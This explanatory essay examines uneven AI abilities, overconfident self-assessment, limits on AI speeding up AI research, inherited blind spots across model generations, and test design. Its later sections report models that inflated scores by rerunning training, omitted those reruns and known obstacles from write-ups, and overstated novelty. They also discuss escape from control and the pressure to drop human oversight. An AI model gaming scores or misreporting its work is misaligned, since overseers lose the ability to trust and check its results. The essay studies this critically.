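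The first stage of training has the opposite effect. The model learns to predict text and is scored on the probabilities it assigns. If it regularly gave too much probability to some group of statements, it could improve its score by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to remove that kind of overconfidence. This fits OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

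But a better scoring rule doesn't ensure good choices. In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, a wrong answer already cost as much as a right one earned, so an attempt was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%. The models acted sensibly on their estimates of success but still made poor choices because those estimates were too high. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule to train and test models, cautions that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model knows its real chance of success.

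### Judges that share the worker's gaps

A second explanation is that a model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks an answer as when it wrote it. Suppose a model gets 30 answers out of 100 wrong, and a reviewer approves all the right answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Six wrong answers get through, and 92% of the approved answers are right. Now suppose that 20 of the 30 errors come from a gap the reviewer shares, so it catches none of those but still catches 80% of the other 10. Then 22 wrong answers get through, and only 76% of the approved answers are right.

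In an extreme example from Suvarna and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B completed a task in only one of 32 attempts but then judged 31 of them successful. On a larger set of tasks, the researchers had three models pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have succeeded 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, and those of the stronger GLM-5.2 succeeded 65% of the time.

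A model that judges answers may also favour its own. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models recognised and favoured text they had written, sometimes even when their own answer was objectively worse. One of those studies found that the bias extends to text by other models from the judge's family. An employer who let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's could end up with the worse one.

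But models' favouritism towards their own code doesn't explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. In a small test they ran, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code.

A different model can still be a useful check if it makes different errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that models mostly get stuck on different steps of a puzzle. But this helps only if the second model works out the step itself. When Kaddour and colleagues' models only predicted success, they overestimated it in similar ways.

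### Signals that models do hold

Models still have some usable information about their own chances of success. Most of Barkan and colleagues' models were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Even Qwen3.5-9B's judgments of its own attempts raised its success rate from 42% to 54%. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of solving math problems without starting to solve them. Its estimates helped predict failure, but the models were much worse at predicting when working with other models would be worth the cost.

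A model's confidence seems to reflect mostly how hard the task is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small agents' confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones better than it separated good from bad attempts at the same task. Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that estimates were, if anything, more informative before the work than after it. These findings suggest that a user should rely on a model's confidence more when deciding whether to hand over a task than when deciding whether to accept the result.

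Asking the same question several times gives another signal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked confident, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was guessing. As with voting on puzzle moves, repetition doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

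## What uneven ability means for AI that improves AI

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. If models come to do all of this work themselves, each generation will build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. How fast and how safely this would happen depends partly on where the models are strong and weak. Some people expect the weak spots to hold back the whole process, while others think strength in coding and experiments is enough to drive it. Some also worry that a model will build its own blind spots into its successor, since models often can't tell when they are past their limit.

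### How much the slow parts hold back the fast ones

If AI speeds up a share p of research s times and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work 20 times faster. That work now takes 4 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 24 days, a speed-up of about 4.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times.

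| Share of research that AI speeds up | Speed-up if s = 5 | Speed-up if s = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |

In the 24-day project, the work that AI can't help with now takes up 83% of the time. Doubling the speed of that work would cut the project to 14 days, an overall speed-up of 7.1. No improvement in the other 80% of the work could match that. OpenAI made a similar point in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). It said that as agents take over more work, tasks that are hard to automate fill more of the researchers' time, and that these tasks or a shortage of computing power could limit progress.

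The formula leaves out the time people spend on the AI's share of the work. Suppose explaining a task to an agent and checking the result takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do the task, and the agent succeeds with probability q. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the task takes on average c + 1 − q of the original time, so delegating saves time only when q is larger than c.

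In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete different kinds of research work on their own. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give more of these figures. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula above to these estimates.

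| Kind of work | Success rate | Speed-up if checking takes 10% of the time | Speed-up if checking takes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Communication | 69% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Analysis | 58% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 1.2 | 0.90 |
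| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.2 | 0.87 |

A figure below 1 means that delegating wastes time. The communication, analysis and infrastructure rows come from a separate breakdown, so the rows may overlap and averaging them would be misleading. They do show that the agents' ability is uneven even within one company's research, and that the agents' value depends heavily on how much checking their work needs. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix, which suggests that 10% is often too low.

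Success rates also rose quickly over the year. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, about half their October rate, and 13% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, about a third of their October rate. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

### The measured speed-up

The most detailed outside estimate of the total effect comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks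 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, however, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Both could be true under Amdahl's law, since a 12-fold gain on about 45% of the work makes the whole about 1.7 times as fast. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and progress also depends on computing power, so the 45% is only an illustration.

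OpenAI's staff gave a less direct answer. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each person produces 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much. But the question was hypothetical, and a team's output isn't simply proportional to its size.

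The index that OpenAI tracks has accelerated much less. iXBT reports that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Still, if heavy use of agents doubled the pace of progress everywhere, OpenAI should show a larger increase, since its researchers use agents constantly.

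Naam offers two explanations for the difference that don't involve AI. One is that Anthropic started out behind its rivals and was partly catching up. The other is that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, as the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. People therefore still disagree about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

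METR's result is also mainly about the strengths in Anthropic's profile. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mostly as assistants. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

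METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. McCandlish justifies the redaction by saying the details would help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't examine the evidence that bears most directly on whether gaps in AI ability slow progress.

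Even if an AI could do every part of the research, its progress might also slow because each improvement is harder to make than the last. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to another that is a fraction g as large. Together they add up to 1/(1 − g) times the original improvement, and the total grows without limit only when g reaches 1. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has a g between 0.1 and 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25% to the original improvement. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

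### Whether strength in coding is enough

In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes that AI's strengths already let it automate a major part of AI research and so speed up everyone who works on it. He notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs, which is about as high as errors in the test allow.

This argument works best if coding is the bottleneck. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to automate engineering sooner than the generation of ideas, and most thought that agents able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate the field. Morris and colleagues cite that work to argue that a model that excels at software engineering could speed up research even if it had few ideas of its own. They add that a model exceptionally good at scheduling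 experiments and optimising low-level code could also ease the shortage of computing power, by letting a laboratory get more out of its existing chips.

Once the engineering is fast, however, the parts of the work that AI can't yet do become the bottleneck, so the argument also depends on how they get done. People can do them, and Clark suggests in a comment on Import AI, his newsletter, that they will put more care into them. In the 100-day example, a researcher who no longer writes code might spend 40 days instead of 20 on choosing and interpreting experiments. The project would then take 44 days instead of 24, but its results might be better, which Amdahl's law doesn't measure. Clark also thinks companies will become faster and need less labour even if AI never gets much better at research ideas.

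The other way is for the models to close the gaps. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The success rate of the company's agents on tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October, which suggests that some gaps can narrow quickly. But that rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it is weak evidence of whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

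Epoch AI tested AI models on the whole research process, from idea to write-up (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. The task was to invent a new method for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes, which human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

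By a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Carrying out an idea was also a bottleneck, even for models that excel at coding tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was still working on the test, and the paper was probably in their training data. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several failed experiments.

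Another test suggests that AI agents' main weakness in research is judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes giving two agents the main question from a different unpublished paper each, with six days to answer it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a $3,000 budget for model use, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They read the literature, set up the computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

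The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets. Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways. Newer models fall short too, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

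People still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed all the core ideas in GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the researchers working on pretraining, the first stage of training, developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had the main idea but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

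The evidence so far clearly shows that strength in coding speeds up research that people direct. No result here shows that coding strength alone lets a model do research without people, and Epoch AI's test is fairly direct evidence that it didn't in mid-2026.

### Blind spots in the next generation

A model that builds its successor helps choose the training data, write the tests and judge the results. If it can't detect one of its own weaknesses, it won't train the successor to avoid that weakness or test for it.

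KataGo, a Go program that misjudges large rings of stones, is the clearest precedent for AI that improves AI. Each new version learned from games that earlier versions had played, so the weakness passed from one version to the next until an outside program built to beat KataGo exposed it.

A simple calculation shows how such a weakness could build up. Suppose a model has 100 faults and can recognise 80 of them. When it builds its successor, it removes four fifths of the faults it recognises and none of the others. Its changes introduce 20 new faults, 16 of which the successor can recognise.

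| Generation | Faults the model recognises | Faults it doesn't recognise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Second | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Third | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Fourth | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Fifth | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Sixth | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Anyone who relied on the models' own reports would see the number of faults fall from 80 to 20 and stay there. But the real total starts to rise again after the third generation, and by the sixth generation the model cannot detect two thirds of the faults.

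The calculation assumes that nobody else looks for the faults. If outside reviewers found a quarter of the hidden faults in each generation, the number still hidden would settle at 16 instead of growing. If generations came twice as fast and reviewers found only an eighth each time, it would settle at 32. Real blind spots can also disappear without review when a successor trains on new data. For example, most newer models pass the original car wash question, although GPT-5.4 still missed many similar ones.

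There is little direct evidence that language models inherit blind spots from the models that train them. Models have begun to train other models, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained OpenAI's smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt. Buntz (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in Sol's system card, its published document on the model's abilities and risks, that Sol sometimes cheats. This doesn't show that Luna learned to cheat from Sol. To find out, researchers could compare Luna's mistakes with Sol's and with those of a similar small model that people had post-trained.

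There is much better evidence that a model's account of its own research can mislead readers. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 both struggled to make progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Scores vary at random from run to run, so the best of many runs looks better than a typical one even if the method does nothing. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

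Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models were cheating on purpose or confused. Either way, Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves, and they conclude that this undercuts the value of using AI for research. In the earlier formula, it raises c, the time spent on checking.

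The problem has not clearly faded in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's safety framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card as stating that this model and its smaller counterpart were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A successor built on such reports could inherit problems that its builder had found but not reported, and a reader would find these as hard to detect as problems the builder had missed.

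Asking an AI to review the work helps only partly. The agents in the two-paper experiment had AI tools review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. In one run, the agent's own reviews were mostly "weak reject" for a paper that the experts rejected outright.

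Speed makes all of this harder to catch. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher every day, or about 46 hours of work. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. Much of it probably needs little review, but the researcher doesn't know which part contains a hidden fault.

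Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate research gains a decisive advantage, so companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the process just as it becomes harder to follow. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September about the dangers of faster progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, OpenAI described how much AI was speeding up its research.

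### A specialist that needs help, or power without common sense

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a jagged profile could make an AI system either safer or more dangerous. A very uneven system may be a specialist that writes excellent code but lacks the persuasion, planning and practical knowledge to carry out a long project, so it depends on people to fill the gaps. The researchers consider such a system less likely to escape human control than one with a smooth profile, partly because people would have to supervise it more.

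But the same profile could describe what they call the "Golem Problem", after the powerful clay servant of Jewish legend. A system that is superhuman in one field but lacks the common sense to act alone might, for the same reason, pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences.

The researchers present both as possibilities and call for studies of how jaggedness relates to actual risks. The 2026 tests include examples of both. Sol couldn't develop a competitive training method by itself, which fits the first possibility. It also inflated its scores in the attempt, which resembles the second, since it was pursuing a number that no longer matched what the researchers wanted. A weakness of the first kind is easy to see in the result, so people get involved, but the inflated score looked like progress until someone checked it.

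The gaps in AI's abilities therefore protect people only if someone still fills them, as OpenAI's researchers do when they reject poor work and choose research directions. If a company removed such researchers to go faster, its AI would lose their supervision while still having the same gaps.

Closing the gaps in a model's abilities also carries risks. Morris and colleagues note that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require several skills together, so they treat it as a warning sign when general ability rises and becomes more even. In their rough example with two tasks, the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while average performance relative to people rose. A model like that has fewer weak spots to slow its research, and its developers have less reason to keep people involved.

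They also consider that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacks. The rising success rates of OpenAI's agents are only weak evidence for this, because people still directed the research behind the better models. KataGo gives reason for doubt, because it had far more practice than any human player and still didn't correct a weakness that its training never exposed.

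## What tests can find, and how to design them

A model can't report weaknesses it fails to detect, so some stay hidden unless somebody tests for them. A test can find a weakness only if it includes tasks the weakness affects, and the chance of that depends on how many tasks the tester uses and how the tester picks them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system always fails on 1% of the tasks in some field, and a tester draws tasks from that field at random. The chance that n tasks include none of that 1% is 0.99^n, so the tester needs 299 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the system fails only half the time on that 1%, the tester needs 598.

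The calculation also works in reverse. After n successes and no failures, the highest plausible failure rate f is the one for which (1 − f)^n equals 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Successes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Repeating a task gives a tester much less information than running a new one. In METR's data, a model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the outcome never varied between runs, a model that passed 50 tasks six times each would have 300 successes, but its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, because only 50 different tasks were tested.

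The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the test. The system with a steepness of 10 passed 80 tasks at difficulties 3 to 6, which limits its failure rate on such tasks to under 4%, but it fails nearly every task at difficulty 8. A milder mismatch between the test and actual use can also mislead. Suppose the tasks a system fails make up 0.1% of a test and 10% of one user's work. The system would pass all of 299 tasks drawn at random from the test 74% of the time, but it would fail one in ten of the user's tasks.

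Random testing almost never reaches some regions. In Bhatia's sliding-tile puzzle, about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a tester would need around nine million random boards for a 95% chance of including one. Bhatia found the failure by deliberately setting up an easy board.

### Searching along a scale

If tasks have a scale of difficulty, most of the tests should be at the difficulties where the success rate starts to change. When the steepness of the curve of success rate against difficulty is known, one task that the system solves half the time gives about as much information about the curve's midpoint as 25 tasks that it solves 99% of the time.

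An adaptive search finds that region by using each result to choose the next task. On a scale from 0 to 16, with the sharp system's midpoint at 7, the tester starts at 8, where the system fails, then tries 4 and then 6, where it succeeds both times. These three tasks place the limit between 6 and 8.

Halving the range like this can go wrong when the decline is gradual. The system with a steepness of 1 has the same midpoint, but it succeeds at difficulty 8 in 27% of attempts. After one lucky success, the search moves up to 12 and never tests a difficulty below 8 again. A staircase is safer. The tester moves up one small step after each success and down one after each failure, so the tasks eventually hover around the difficulty where the system succeeds half the time. If the tester moves up only after three successes in a row, the tasks hover around the difficulty where the system succeeds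 79% of the time, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. This is close to the 80% level that METR reports.

To measure how steep the curve is, the tester needs tasks on both sides of the midpoint, since every curve passes through 50% at the midpoint itself. With 20 tasks at difficulty 6 and 20 at difficulty 8, the gradual system would succeed on about 15 of the easier tasks and 5 of the harder ones, and the sharp system on all of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones. These 40 tasks are far more informative than the earlier 80, which couldn't distinguish a sharp limit at 7 from a gradual one at 12.

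The search depends on having tasks beyond the limit, and testers often run out of them, as METR did when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. It also assumes that success never rises with difficulty. With Bhatia's puzzle model, a search that began in the middle would have moved on to harder boards and missed the failures on the easiest ones. A tester should therefore reserve some tasks for random points across the whole difficulty scale, including the easiest levels.

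### Changing one feature at a time

When several features of a task change together, you can't tell which one caused a fall in success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It is much harder than a single addition but takes no more skill in arithmetic. Multiple-choice questions instead make models look more capable, because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing among four options.

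Li and colleagues' pairs of questions avoid this problem because the two versions differ by one small edit. If a model reliably gets one right and the other wrong, the edit causes the difference.

But a tester who changes only one feature at a time can miss failures that depend on a combination. In one version of Bansal's game, the AI adviser Marvin was wrong only about small circles. A tester who started from a large red square and changed size, shape and colour in turn would try a small red square, a large red circle and a large blue square, and Marvin is right about all of them.

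A tester can check every pair of feature values without trying every combination. Ten features with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen objects can cover every pairing of values for any two features. At least one of the six would therefore expose a failure like Marvin's. The tester could then change that object one feature at a time to find which two features matter.

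### Looking for failures on purpose

A tester who has an idea of where a system might fail can find the failure with far fewer tests. If aiming the tests raises the share that land in the failing region from one in a hundred to one in ten, 29 tests give the same 95% chance of finding it as 299 random ones. Based on the failures already described, testers can try questions with a cue that usually points to the right answer, tasks that are too easy to appear in training data, and inputs close to a cutoff. They can also train a second program to search for failures, which is how Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones.

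The failure rate in such a search differs from the failure rate in use, because the tester has deliberately picked hard cases. A tester who knows how common those cases are in real work can correct for this. Suppose a suspect region makes up 1% of real work, and the tester spends 30 of 300 tests on it. The system fails 24 of those 30 and passes the other 270. The raw failure rate is 8%, but failures in the region affect only about 0.8% of real work. Even with 270 successes elsewhere, the failure rate there could be up to about 1.1%, so the total could be as high as 1.9%.

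A directed search covers only weaknesses that somebody thought of or the attacking program could reach. Tseng and colleagues' attackers, for example, mostly found variants of the same ring. It makes sense to use part of the budget for random tasks too, since they can turn up a failure nobody suspected.

### Tasks that people would hand over

A random sample represents only the collection it is drawn from. Vafa and colleagues showed that people choose what to give an AI based on what they expect of it, and in Gans's model a benchmark that counts every gap once understates the errors that users encounter. A test meant to predict results in use should therefore draw on the work that people would delegate.

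Morris and colleagues describe three ways to divide that work into categories. Testers can use cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which need only ten to twenty categories but may not predict how a model does in a job. They can use practical skills, which are easier for users to understand but far more numerous. Morris and colleagues mention one list of 232 work activities and another of about 14,000 skills. Testers can also use records of what people already do with AI, which show real demand but change with time and place.

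Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each of 20 categories takes about 6,000 tasks, all completed without a failure. Doing the same for 232 work activities takes about 69,000, and for 14,000 skills about 4.2 million. Broader categories require fewer tests but can hide gaps, since a model that passes every "reasoning" test may still fail at one kind of reasoning. Records of use help testers decide which categories need the most tests. But these records leave out tasks that people stopped giving to AI after a bad experience, so a tester who relies on them alone may never learn that a newer model can do those tasks.

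### Profiles and a single number

Testing several categories of task loses most of its benefit if the tester reports only one average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Anyone using that average as a forecast would give the model the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, notes that one model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others, because the tests demand different levels of the same abilities.

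The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose is a compromise. It reduces a profile to one number, but that number measures how uneven the profile is. The calculation has two steps. The first converts the model's score x on each task into a distance from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ, and cuts off extreme values:

z = (x − μ)/σ, limited to the range from −3 to 3

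The second step takes the standard deviation of these z-scores across all the tasks:

J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

Here z̄ is the average of the z-scores. A model that is the same distance above people on every task, or the same distance below them on every task, has a J of 0.

| | Mathematics competition (people: 6.24 on average, σ 3.5) | Visual puzzles (people: 64.2% on average, σ 22.8) | Average z | J |
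|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores were 1.99 and −1.02, so its J was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, so its z-scores were closer together and its J was about 0.6 lower. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method and leave real estimates for future research.

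The example also shows some of the index's limits. The competition has 15 questions, so full marks give a z-score of 2.50, whereas full marks on the puzzles give only 1.57. A model that got full marks on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47 and look somewhat jagged. Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may be because Gemini's mathematics score was approaching the maximum.

J also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding two more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did just as well would lower its J from 1.50 to 1.30 without any change in the model. The cutoff hides the largest differences, because a model eight standard deviations above people on one task and four above them on another gets a 3 for both and a J of 0. Morris and colleagues concede that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. But the index is partly meant to flag superhuman spikes,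 and any cutoff hides some of them.

Most importantly, J doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. A model that excels at poetry and is weak at chemistry could have the same J as one with the opposite profile, though a safety team would treat them very differently. J is best used alongside the full profile, to track one model family over time on a fixed set of tasks.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

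A profile is more useful if it can predict how a model will do on an untested task. Zhou and colleagues try to make this possible by rating the tasks as well as scoring the models. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating what a question demands, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

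GPT-4o used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against people's. They then tested 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, so adding a new model doesn't change the scale, whereas this can happen when testers infer difficulty from the models' results.

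The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success on individual questions from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two methods that work from the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model and a method that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what words mean). The table gives the average AUROC, the measure of discrimination.

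| What the predictor faced | Rated demands | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A forecast that gives each question the model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5. On unseen tasks, the ratings have a small advantage over the fine-tuned Llama, as the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out, but their forecasts are much better calibrated. On unseen benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama. Training the predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

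In its summary, Microsoft reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88, the highest of the 15 models. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy. The figures in the table all come from the 2025 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

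These forecasts look much better than models' forecasts of their own performance, which had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64 on Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks. But the comparison favors the ratings, because questions that range from trivial to very hard are easier to sort than 100 tasks that are all hard.

The method is weakest where users most need it. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the top of each curve's range is poorly measured. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20 where success is zero and gave it half the total weight, so each curve's steepness partly reflects that assumption.

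The scales also don't isolate a single demand. To measure how success falls as one demand rises, the researchers use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that one. When the measured demand is at level 2, the others can be at most 2, but when it is at level 4, they can be up to 4, so several may rise together.

The ratings also leave out any requirement the rater overlooks. The question about walking to the car wash looks like the one about walking there to buy a gift card. If the rating model misses the hidden requirement, both get the same ratings and the same forecast. Rated demands can therefore help predict a general decline in success, but Li and colleagues' pairs are better for finding sudden failures like this one.

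### Warning levels in safety frameworks

AI developers also use tests to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published rules for this. Companies can't test continuously, so one approach is to set a warning level that a model should reach before the dangerous one.

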